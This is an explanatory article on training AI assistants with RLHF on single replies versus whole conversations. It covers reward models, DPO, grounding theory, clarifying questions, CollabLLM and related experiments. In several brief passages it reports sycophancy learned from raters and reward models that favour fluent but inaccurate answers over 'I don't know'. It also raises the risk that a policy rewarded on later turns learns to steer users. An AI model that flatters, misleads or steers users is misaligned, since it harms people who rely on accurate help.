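# Training AI assistants on single replies or on the understanding a conversation builds

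## How assistants are trained on single replies, and what shared understanding requires

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text one word or fragment at a time. A model fresh from its first training on web text can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further. A central part of that later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In its usual form people rate one reply at a time. (A turn is one message by either side; a reply is always a turn by the assistant.)

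Users often need more than one reply to get what they want. They want the assistant to understand their goal and finish the task, and they are better off if they leave with correct beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether ratings of single replies fail to measure these outcomes, and about what developers should reward instead.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The procedure took its standard shape in 2022 with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on demonstrations written by people. Then it collects human comparisons of the model's outputs and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, it tunes the assistant to score well on the reward model. OpenAI used a modest amount of data, with about 13,000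 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step, and a team of about 40 contractors.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected its comparisons during live chats. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two candidate replies, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The chat continued from the chosen reply, and a conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

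Write $x$ for the conversation up to the reply and $y_1$, $y_2$ for the two candidates. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one to the other depends on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

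Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The developer fits the reward model by making the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a winning reply $y_w$ and a losing reply $y_l$.

The model in training is the policy $\pi$, a rule that maps a conversation so far to a distribution over replies. Tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

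$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D$ is a stock of prompts. The second term penalizes drift away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples replies from the policy, scores each with the reward model and shifts the policy in small steps towards the higher-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy for this objective satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term in $x$ alone, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula,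 so the developer can train the policy on the preference pairs directly.

### What the score leaves out

In single-reply training, each reply is scored given the conversation so far, without knowledge of what follows. The context $x$ can contain every earlier turn, and the rater sees those turns too, so the model can learn from more than isolated questions. But the user's answer, the assistant's next reply and the way the conversation ends do not affect the score. Even in Anthropic's set-up, where the same crowdworker continued the conversation, each choice was recorded before its consequences appeared.

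Reinforcement learning has names for the two cases. In a contextual bandit a context arrives, the learner takes one action and collects a reward, and the episode is over. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses the term for its own training, which presents a customer's prompt, takes one response, computes a reward and stops. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, an action also changes the situation in which the next action takes place. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, write the problem in this second form. With $s_t$ for the state of the conversation (the user's goals, what the two have said, how far the task has got), $y_t$ for the reply and $u_t$ for whatever one chooses to reward,

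$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big].$$

$T$ is the horizon, the number of turns that the objective takes into account, and setting $T=1$ gives back the bandit.

Suppose a user asks for a train connection but forgets to name the day. The assistant can guess, and be right half the time, or ask. If only a correct connection earns reward, then on a horizon of one reply the guess is worth 0.5 and the question is worth nothing. If the user's answer lets the next reply be right nine times in ten, then on a horizon of two replies the question is worth 0.9, minus any penalty for the delay. A rater who considers later replies could give the question that value even on a horizon of one. If every rating measured how well the conversation would go from that point on, given good replies later, then picking the top-rated reply each time would also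 be the best policy over the whole conversation. A horizon of one is therefore short-sighted only to the extent that the ratings ignore what happens later.

The comparisons have another limit, which better foresight does not remove. Both candidates answer the same conversation $x$, and Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any quantity that depends only on $x$ to all the scores changes none of the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore rank two replies to one conversation, but they contain no information about which of two different conversations is going better. This is harmless in a bandit, where the policy has no influence on $x$, but it matters across several turns, because the assistant's early replies help determine the later $x$.

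A longer horizon brings its own problems. When a conversation with six replies ends well, it is hard to tell which replies contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Training over several turns also needs a live person or a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) to supply the user's next messages, whereas bandit training needs only a file of prompts.

### How conversations become training prompts

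Lambert (2026) says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, though some collect one at every reply. Those who do commonly "unroll" the conversation into one training prompt per reply. A chat with four replies becomes four prompts: the user's opening message, the first three messages, the first five, and the first seven. Each prompt is used to train a single reply and omits everything that came later in the chat.

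*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes a side effect of this called covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs in training and in use. The earlier assistant turns in an unrolled prompt come from the dataset, so some other model wrote them. In use, the assistant continues from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them.

Collecting ratings throughout a conversation also raises the question of who should give them. Lambert reports a worry, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that the person who writes the prompts should perhaps not rate the replies, because having people rate replies to their own prompts may teach sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. But a conversation has to continue in real time, so splitting the two jobs between people makes long conversations impractical to collect.

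Post-training has changed a great deal since 2022, but its horizon has changed only partly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, combines about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs with a small stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 (2025) relied mainly on such checking and kept preference reward models for a final stage. Several 2026 recipes, including those for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, train specialist models and then distil them into one. A checker that verifies the answer to a mathematics problem still scores one response to one prompt. Coding agents learn over long runs of actions, but most of those actions are exchanges with a computer, not with a person whose wishes they must work out. Lambert still lists the usual horizon of RLHF as a single step, and notes that developers can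 model several turns as a longer one. It is hard to know how often the leading companies do this, because they have not released full details of their training.

Open models allow a more direct check. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *TURNWISE* that the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes consist mainly of single-turn data (one user message and one reply). They took instructions from a standard chat test, placed related exchanges before them (up to eight user turns in all), and had GPT-4.1 judge each model's reply against the same model's reply to the instruction alone. A score of 50% would mean that the preceding conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, GPT-5.2 47.6% and Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%. Only one of the ten models, Qwen 3 8B, scored above 50%. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to supervised fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score from 30.1%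 to 42.9%, but somewhat lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Adding them to DPO training raised its score from 35.0% to 41.2% with almost no such loss.

Both changes gave the model practice at replying after longer contexts, but neither lengthened the horizon. So some failures in conversation come from a shortage of suitable data, which developers can fix within single-reply training. The test cannot measure the other failures because its conversations are fixed in advance. Every user message is self-contained, and the tested model's replies can neither draw out a missing fact nor mislead the user.

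### What it takes to be understood

The usual account of how people come to understand each other in conversation comes from psychology. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, start from common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share and take each other to share. They argue that people look for positive evidence that the other person has understood them. In their view, earlier theories required too little, because they added the content of an utterance to the common ground as soon as someone spoke it, or as long as nobody objected.

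One of their examples comes from a corpus of recorded English conversation. One man asks another, "how much does Norman get off". The second man says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". On the first attempt, the first man utters the question but doesn't succeed in asking it, because the second man hasn't caught it. The "oh" shows that the second man has now caught the question, and his answer shows how he understood it. The first man accepts that reading by letting the answer stand. If the answer had been six hundred pounds a month, he would have learned that the second man thought the question was about money rather than time off.

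A contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Both must come to believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and grounding is the process of reaching that shared belief. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe three common kinds of evidence: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn, and continued attention. How much evidence people need depends on their purpose. Listeners repeat a book's identification number aloud as they write it down, but they don't repeat gossip word for word. People also try to keep the total work of both sides low, so more checking isn't always better, and a clarifying question is worth asking when it saves more effort than it takes.

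Utterances that build shared understanding are called grounding acts. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) count three kinds: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. They found fewer of these in the output of language models than in human conversation.

In the theory, an assistant's reply is both the acceptance phase of the user's message and a new presentation. A rater of single replies can often tell whether the assistant understood the message. The rater can't tell whether the user understood the reply, because that becomes apparent only in the user's next turn, after the reply has been scored.

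### Four targets and six positions

"A good conversation" can mean at least four things, and a training signal that captures one may miss the others.

- Approval of a reply is what raters express when they pick one candidate over another.
- Success of the conversation is whether the user has what they came for at the end of it.
- The assistant's grasp of the user's intent is whether it has worked out what the user meant, including what they left unsaid.
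- The truth of the user's later beliefs is whether what they now think is correct.

The founding papers of RLHF already report gaps between some of these. OpenAI's labelers had not written the prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a labeler may read a prompt differently from how its writer intended. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Its reward models also scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Grounding does not guarantee truth either, because common ground consists of shared beliefs, which can be false even when two parties understand each other perfectly.

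Six positions on what to reward divide the field:

- A reply should earn its score from the conversation that follows it, which a developer can estimate by playing the conversation forward with real or simulated users.
- Raters should compare two whole conversations instead of two replies, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues propose in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024).
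- Developers should train for common ground directly, so that the assistant asks, checks and acknowledges where the conversation calls for it.
- Users or evaluators should judge advice by hindsight rating, that is, after its consequences are known.
- The reward should be the user's learning gain, the improvement in their score on a test between the start of the conversation and the end.
- The reward should stay on the next reply alone, because a policy that gains from a user's later messages also gains from steering the user.

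## The case for scoring a reply by the conversation that follows it

The case for scoring a reply by what follows it usually begins with clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observed that leading assistants often answered one reading of an ambiguous request without asking which the user meant. In their opening example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one sense of the word "football". They suspect that the ratings are responsible. A rater comparing a complete answer with a clarifying question cannot see where the question would lead, and so tends to choose the answer even when it rests on a guess.

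Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *COLLABLLM* that replies that each score well may not add up to a good result. Their example is a user who wants to write an engaging article. An assistant can draft a good introduction in one reply and a good conclusion in another, but the two may not fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone adds no text to the article, but it may improve the article more than another paragraph would.

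### What a rating of the question misses

Suppose that 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. A direct answer to the commoner reading satisfies 60% of them. A question, followed by an answer that fits the user's choice, satisfies 95%. If a satisfied user counts as 1 and the extra turn costs each user $c$, then asking is worth $0.95 - c$ and answering is worth $0.60$, so asking wins whenever

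$$c < 0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35.$$

The same rule shows when not to ask. If 95% of users shared one reading, a direct answer would satisfy as many people as a question would, so even a tiny penalty for asking would make answering the better choice.

A rating of the reply alone doesn't measure the benefit of asking a clarifying question. Suppose each rater has one of the two readings in mind. The 60% with the more common reading are shown exactly the answer they wanted and a question, and they pick the answer. Even if all the other raters pick the question, the answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices scores the answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A policy trained on that reward model will learn to answer rather than ask.

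Showing raters the rest of the conversation does not fully solve the problem. Someone with the more common reading would still rather get the answer immediately than be asked a clarifying question and get the same answer one turn later, so the vote would stay at 60 to 40. The question scores higher only if the developer continues the conversation for users who meant different things and averages how well they fare, instead of counting which option more of them prefer.

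The example also assumes that a wrong answer ends the conversation, which favours asking. In a real conversation the user can say "I meant the other one". If all of the 40% who get a wrong answer do so, and 95% of them then get what they want, answering first satisfies 98% of users, and only the 40% have to correct the assistant. If a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.85, and answering first scores higher unless reading and correcting a wrong answer lowers the score by more than about 0.33. The case for asking is strongest when a wrong answer is long or hard to undo, or when users may not notice that the assistant misread them.

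### Double-turn preferences

Zhang and colleagues turned the argument into a way of labelling training data, which they call double-turn preferences. They started from factual questions to which several annotators had given answers. Where the answers differ, each one stands for a user who meant something different. For each request a model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A user simulator, which knows the answer that a given user expects, then responds to each clarifying question, and an answering model gives its final answer. With $k$ users, the score of a clarifying question $q$ is the share who end up with the answer they expected:

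$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one they receive. A direct answer gets the share of users whose expected answer it matches. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask when asking gains nothing. The ranking then supplies the winning and losing replies for DPO. Human annotators could play the users themselves, but in the experiments simulated users did all of it.

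The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries. Annotators had marked 1,172 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. Systems were scored by F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its own answers that are right. A system that asks a clarifying question gets credit for an answer only when it gives that answer to the user who wanted it.

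| Training | Assistant replies per request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with a single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO with double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Free to ask or answer, DPO with double-turn preferences | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

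Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points when both methods ranked the same sets of candidate questions. The reward model was trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The comparison is good evidence that a model of single-reply ratings is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't test the original suspicion that raters score questions lower than answers, because every candidate was a question.

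The gap between asking and answering directly is harder to interpret. Systems that ask get a second turn and new information from the user, while systems that answer directly get no feedback on a wrong answer. The simulated user also knows the expected answer, which a person asking a factual question normally does not. Zhang and colleagues discarded the simulated user's responses that contained the answer, but a response can still hint at it. On unambiguous questions, which need no clarification, Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked a question first, so some of the improvement probably comes from such hints.

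The results also depend on how the look-ahead score is calculated. Zhang and colleagues tried a second version, based on the probability the model assigned to each expected answer after the user's response. With Llama 2, it gave an F1 of 27.2, slightly worse than the single-turn reward model. The main results also rely on separate models for asking and answering. Merging the two, as a working assistant would require, lowered scores by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

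The last row of the table describes a model that has to decide when to ask. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of requests directly. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it did so in the right cases, meaning those where the request was clear and its direct answer would have been correct. It made the right decision 61.9% of the time. Choosing at random at the same rate scored 55.4%, a prompt that told a model to reason about ambiguity first scored 60.1%, and a separate model trained to make the decision scored 57.7%. However, the double-turn model agreed with human labels of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the separately trained model and 52.1% for chance. The results differ because the double-turn model was trained on whether a question helps it reach the expected answer, which overlaps only loosely with whether a person would find the request unclear.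 Its final answers were only slightly better, with an F1 of 24.3 against 23.4 with random timing.

### CollabLLM's reward

Double-turn preferences look one exchange ahead and suit questions with short answers. CollabLLM, from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, applies the idea to longer tasks such as writing a document. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for a candidate reply, $g$ for the user's goal and $\tau$ for the rest of the conversation. Wu and colleagues define the multiturn-aware reward of the reply as

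$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[R^*(x, y, \tau \mid g)\big].$$

A reply's score is the average score of the whole conversation over the ways it might continue after that reply. To estimate this average, the program generates three continuations per candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Playing each one to its end would take a lot of compute, so a look-ahead window $w$ limits how many further turns count, and the main experiments set $w = 2$. The candidates share the same history and differ only in the reply, so the developer can attribute the difference between their average scores to the reply. This solves credit assignment directly, but the estimate is noisy because, with three samples, an outcome that is either right or wrong can only average 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

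The conversation's score has an extrinsic part, which depends on the user's goal, and an intrinsic part, which does not:

$$R^* \simeq \underbrace{S(\text{final result}, \text{reference})}_{\text{extrinsic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-\min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}\big)}_{\text{intrinsic}}.$$

$S$ compares the final result with a reference solution, for instance by running the code or checking the answer. The token term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and corresponds to $c$ in the example of the two readings. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so an exchange of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.05, and a question that raised the chance of a correct solution by 0.35 would offset the penalty for up to 700 tokens. For documents, which are longer, $\lambda$ is 0.0001. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model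 gives for qualities such as engagement.

The paper's instructions for judging interactivity give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the training reward also counts interactivity, a question can earn reward both for improving the final result and simply for being asked. A model trained this way might ask more questions even if they achieved nothing.

To produce training data, GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies at each turn and the program ranked them by multiturn-aware reward. The conversation then continued from the best one. The simulated user had instructions to make vague requests at first, make occasional mistakes and keep to its goal. How well such instructions reproduce real users is a separate question. Wu and colleagues collected 500 conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best replies, or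 trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse ones. In later stages they used PPO and online DPO, in which the model in training takes part in the simulated conversations. None of this needs human labels or a separately trained reward model.

Wu and colleagues tested what looking ahead contributes with an ablation, which removes one component of a method at a time. On the document task, they compared windows of one, two and three turns with three rewards based only on the immediate reply: a language model's rating of its helpfulness, the extrinsic score, and the extrinsic and intrinsic scores combined. The combined score is the most informative comparison because it includes everything in the full method, even the term for engagement, except the continuation. Looking ahead produced documents closer to the target, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than any of the immediate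 rewards. Longer windows generally helped, and two turns gave the best balance between improvement and computation. The ablation covered only one of the three tasks.

In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. The untrained model writes one immediately, converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and common words without asking. The user later corrects some of these assumptions, but the final code still fails. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test. Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies with each of the different rewards. The helpfulness rating was higher for the code. The extrinsic score was zero for both replies, because the code was wrong and CollabLLM's questions contained no solution. The combined immediate score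 was slightly higher for the questions, and the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for them, especially with windows of two and three turns.

### Results on three tasks

All three tests used simulated users. In the first, the user wanted a document resembling one of 100 articles from the website Medium, and the result was scored with BLEU, which measures how much its phrasing overlaps with the target's. The second used 600 programming problems and measured how much of the final code passed its tests. The third used 200 hard competition math problems. Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with the original Llama model and with the same Llama model given a long prompt to ask questions and be proactive.

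| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted to be proactive | CollabLLM (online DPO) | Gain over the prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 1.8 points (5%) |
| Code (pass rate, %) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 points (18%) |
| Mathematics (accuracy, %) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 points (32%) |

The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is an average of relative gains. The average absolute gain is 2.6 points. The relative gains for code and mathematics are large because the starting scores were low. After training, the model still failed five in every six mathematics problems, and its four-point gain in mathematics amounts to eight problems out of 200. PPO did better than online DPO on documents (38.5) and code (14.0) but worse on mathematics (13.0).

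Conversations were also 8% to 18% shorter than with the prompted model. Interactivity rose most, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, from 34 to 52 on code and from 46 to 60 on mathematics. Since the reward included a term for engagement, the higher interactivity scores mainly confirm that the training worked as designed. The shorter conversations and better results are stronger evidence that the extra questions were useful.

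### Asking when there is no need

A model that has learned to ask clarifying questions may ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested this with a version of CollabLLM trained only on the coding task, using Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and later goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because "left" could mean leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The test scores whether a model correctly chooses to ask or answer, so a direct answer to a clear question counts as right even if its content is wrong.

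| Model | Right choice on ambiguous questions | Right choice on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM asked about more than half of the ambiguous questions, roughly three times as many as the original model. On clear questions its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so it asked needlessly about more than a quarter of them. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of question is still higher than the original model's (62.6% against 53.3%), but that average counts both kinds equally. If asking needlessly and failing to ask are equally bad, the training improves an assistant's choices only when more than about a third of its users' questions are ambiguous, and makes them worse when fewer are.

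### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement and made notes about what they wanted to say. They then worked on the text for at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. The assistant could not see the notes. Participants rated the interaction every three turns and rated the document and the whole experience at the end, on scales from 1 to 10.

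CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.5. Of its users, 56.9% called their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who had the original model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They were also 17.6% more satisfied overall and took 10.4% less time than users of the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two assistants rose over the conversation. CollabLLM's users needed 15.6% less time than users of the prompted assistant, which suggests that training had taught it more than a general habit of asking questions.

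Users had different complaints about each assistant. One user of the original model wrote that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A user of the prompted model said that it asked the same questions over and over. Some users praised CollabLLM for raising points they had never thought of, but one of them complained that it asked for information already given and knew too little about a recent sporting event. Asking for something the user has already said is a failure of common ground, and rewarding a model for asking questions does not by itself prevent it.

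Ratings of satisfaction and document quality do not measure understanding. A participant can be pleased with a text that strays from what they meant to say or contains false claims. The notes would have allowed a better test, in which an independent reader compared each finished document with what its writer had planned. The simulated tasks come closer to measuring the assistant's grasp of intent, because they compare the result with a goal that the assistant had to discover, but in those tasks a program simulates the user.

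### Changing the score at the end

Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows it rewards only the qualities that the final score measures. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) tested this on conversations about research. They trained Llama and Qwen models on 8,620 synthetic conversations, once with CollabLLM's reward and once with a broader reward that also scores justification, logical flow, novelty and format. CollabLLM's reward made replies shorter but less rigorous. On a test of science conversations, Llama's average reply shrank from 469 to 298 tokens. A language model that compared the resulting conversations preferred those produced with the broader reward for all four models tested, and in 65.3% of cases when the replies were equally long. In a blind study, experts also found the replies produced with the broader reward more novel and reported fewer hallucinations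 in them.

The new reward had mixed effects on problem solving. On MINT, a benchmark that gives a model five exchanges to solve a problem, the 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded 47.1% of the time before any of this training, 43.4% after training with CollabLLM's reward and 36.9% after training with the science-aware one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen improved, from 66.1% before training to 68.6% with CollabLLM's reward and 69.6% with the science-aware one. Training that raises the score for the style of a research conversation can evidently make one model worse at solving problems but not another.

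Who gives the score also matters. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in simulated conversations, with rewards from either the simulated user or an outside judge. The assistant rewarded by the simulated user met more of the requirements in a test built from real chats, and its training took much less computing power.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

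*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repeated CollabLLM's training on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and found almost no benefit. Accuracy in mathematics conversations stayed at 82.3%. The BLEU score on documents rose from 32.2 to 33.1, but this rise was smaller than the variation between runs of the untrained model. The training used offline DPO, which learns from conversations generated in advance and so has the same covariate shift problem as unrolled prompts.

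Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much harm this mismatch can do. If the trained model's behaviour differs from that of the model that wrote the data by $\varepsilon_i$ at turn $i$, the difference in total reward over $H$ turns is at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward at one turn. An early deviation counts more because it changes every later turn. With the same deviation $\varepsilon$ at each of six turns, the limit is $21\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$, compared with $\varepsilon R_{\max}$ for a single turn. The formula gives a worst case and does not predict how large the actual loss will be.

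Their experiments support the explanation for mathematics, where reinforcement learning on fixed conversation histories reached 85.0% and training in live simulated conversations reached 89.3%. On documents, however, live training reduced the BLEU score to 26.1, below the untrained model's score. When they replaced the prompted user simulator with one they had trained for the purpose, the results improved to 91.5% in mathematics and 34.6 on documents. The failed reproduction is therefore evidence against CollabLLM's offline recipe more than against looking ahead. It also suggests that the original gains in mathematics came partly from a weak starting point, since Wu's base model solved 11% of its problems and Gemma solved 82%.

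Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, found a similar difference between training methods. They applied CollabLLM's recipe to Qwen3.5-2B, using 200 mathematics problems expanded into about 5,000 examples. Fine-tuning on the selected replies cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 62.9% to 40.3%. PPO with live simulated conversations did not reduce accuracy, which was 67.4% after training.

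The same study gives some evidence of how the training changes the model. Shekkizhar and colleagues had models write the user's next message after their own reply and counted how often it was a genuine reaction to that reply. Untrained models mostly repeated the original request or carried on as the assistant. On a test of instruction-following, the rate for Qwen3.5-2B rose from 1% to 10% with PPO and to 48% with fine-tuning, although neither method had trained it to write user messages. A reward for the later conversation should encourage this improvement in producing what might come next. But the fine-tuned version, which improved the most, had also lost the most ability in arithmetic.

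### Whether looking ahead is necessary

An assistant can also learn to ask clarifying questions from a reward that doesn't depend on later turns. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge each question by itself, for example on whether it was clear, specific and aimed at the missing information. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 46.2% of simulated booking tasks, up from 25.6%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. If single-reply ratings undervalue questions, one remedy is to give the judge criteria for a good question.

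The outcome of the conversation still influenced the training through the choice of data. Acikgoz and colleagues built the training dialogues around ambiguous requests and kept only those in which clarification led to success, so the judge did not have to decide whether a question was worth asking. Their reward does not penalize needless questions, and they acknowledge that in other settings this could teach an assistant to ask long or repetitive ones. Look-ahead has an advantage here because it can score the same question high in one conversation and low in another.

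Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between training on single replies and training on whole conversations in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm. One copy learned to write single replies to real conversation histories, while the others held whole conversations with simulated users and were scored on each conversation. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real chats, the single-reply copy beat all three copies whose simulated user was a prompted language model, as in CollabLLM, in 57% to 63% of comparisons. It tied with a copy whose simulator had been trained on real users' messages.

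WildBench scores one reply to a fixed history, which is what the single-reply copy was trained to produce, so asking a question can't lead to a better reply later. In full simulated conversations, the copy trained with the better simulator scored higher than the single-reply copy every time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The copies trained with prompted simulators did not consistently beat the single-reply copy. Training on a longer horizon therefore helped slightly, and only when the simulated users behaved enough like real ones.

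Suh and colleagues then ran a study with 283 people, modelled on CollabLLM's, in which participants worked on a text and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with a prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Participants did not try the single-reply copy, so the study cannot show whether people would notice the benefit of the longer horizon.

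## The case for comparing whole conversations

CollabLLM needs a formula to score a finished conversation, and on its three tasks part of that score came from a reference solution. A lesson or a consultation usually doesn't have one. But someone who reads transcripts of two lessons on photosynthesis can often tell which went better, even if they could not give either one a mark. Shani and colleagues therefore collect preferences between complete conversations and train the assistant on them.

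Their argument against rating replies one at a time applies to more than clarifying questions. A seller's very high opening price may be the first step in a good strategy, even if it looks like a mistake on its own. Comparing whole conversations can also show which of two different conversations is going better, because the two may diverge as early as the first reply. Comparing two replies to the same conversation can't show this.

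### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

A conversation starts from a context $c$, such as the topic of a lesson. The state $x_h$ is the conversation up to the assistant's $h$-th reply, and the action $y_h$ is that reply. The user's next message then leads to the state $x_{h+1}$ with probability $p(x_{h+1} \mid c, x_h, y_h)$, which the assistant does not control. After $H$ replies, the conversation ends in a final state $z$. The only feedback is $P(z \succ z' \mid c)$, the probability that a judge prefers $z$ to another finished conversation $z'$ from the same context. Averaging this probability over the conversations that two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that $\pi$ wins a comparison with $\pi'$.

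To train individual replies, the algorithm has to turn this chance of winning into a value for each one. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) defines the value of a reply as

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(z \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k=h}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_k)\big) \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big].$$

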